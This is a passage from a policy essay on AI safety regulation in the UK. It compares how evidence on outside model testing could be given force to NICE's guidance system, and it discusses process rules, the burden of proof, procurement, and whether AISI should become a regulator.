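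The two sides are closer than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures that governments could adopt immediately, including independent risk assessments. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had fully adopted independent risk assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea had partly adopted them.

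Outside testing counts as a process rule only if the findings have no direct consequences. A duty to let outsiders test a model and publish the results would mainly produce information. If a bad result blocked the release, the rule would limit what the developer could sell and would therefore need strong evidence. The six-week wait is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues describe process rules as light, but in the example above the delay costs the developer £60 million, while the tests cost only £2 million.

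In medicine, a company must prove its case before it can sell a drug or the NHS has to pay for it. Under Bommasani and colleagues' standard, the government would have to show that an AI risk is real before making a demanding rule. Evidence synthesis can't decide who should bear the burden of proof, because that depends on whether it is worse to delay a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

### Weaker forms of authority

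A government could give safety findings some force without making them binding, for example by requiring developers to explain any departure from them. In the egg-freezing case, the High Court held that a commissioner departing from NICE's guidelines must give clear reasons and cannot simply disagree with the science. Under a similar rule, a developer that allowed one week of testing instead of the recommended six would have to publish its reasons. It could cite the cost, but it could not just assert that its own tests were good enough.

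ICBs can lawfully reject NICE's IVF advice for financial reasons, and their response to it suggests that a duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice would not persuade many developers to adopt a costly practice. Publishing reasons might still affect AI companies more than ICBs, because customers can switch to a rival more easily than patients can change ICB. Lawyers and insurers could also use the explanations. California already requires developers to describe how they take account of recognised standards, so the main thing missing is a body whose findings they would have to address.

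A government could also refuse to buy any model that independent testers had not examined, without passing a law on private sales. But the developer might sell a tested version to the government and an untested one to everyone else, and a department that urgently wanted a model would be tempted to accept weak evidence. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* argues against leaving procurement to ensure that public bodies adopt trustworthy AI, and notes that no regulator is directly responsible for monitoring its adoption.

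The government could instead make a few practices compulsory and leave the rest as advice. NICE is trying this for medical devices, choosing only topics that would benefit from a mandate and have enough evidence for a firm decision. Outside testing of AI systems would benefit from a mandate, because it costs enough for developers to cut it short and many safety specialists support it, but the evidence is not yet strong enough for a firm decision. A short, provisional duty to give testers access and publish their findings would help to supply that evidence, so it would be easier to justify than a permanent list of tests.

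Each of these options raises the question of whether the body that reviews the evidence should also enforce its findings. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and charities, argued that AISI should be independent but should not become a regulator, because as a regulator it would lose its status as a trusted technical body. One of the paper's models was the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data while another body has the regulatory powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become a regulator that can enforce safety standards.

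NICE offers a way to combine the two, although neither organisation cites it. It reviews the evidence and makes the recommendation, but it does not police commissioners or fine them. Their duty to fund what it recommends comes from regulations that Parliament can change without altering how NICE assesses a drug. AISI could similarly publish findings on safety practices, while a separate law specified which practices developers had to follow and another body enforced it. Developers might still become less open with AISI once its findings could cost them money. Drug companies share their data with NICE because they hope to gain from its decision, and a law on AI testing would have to compel or reward disclosure.
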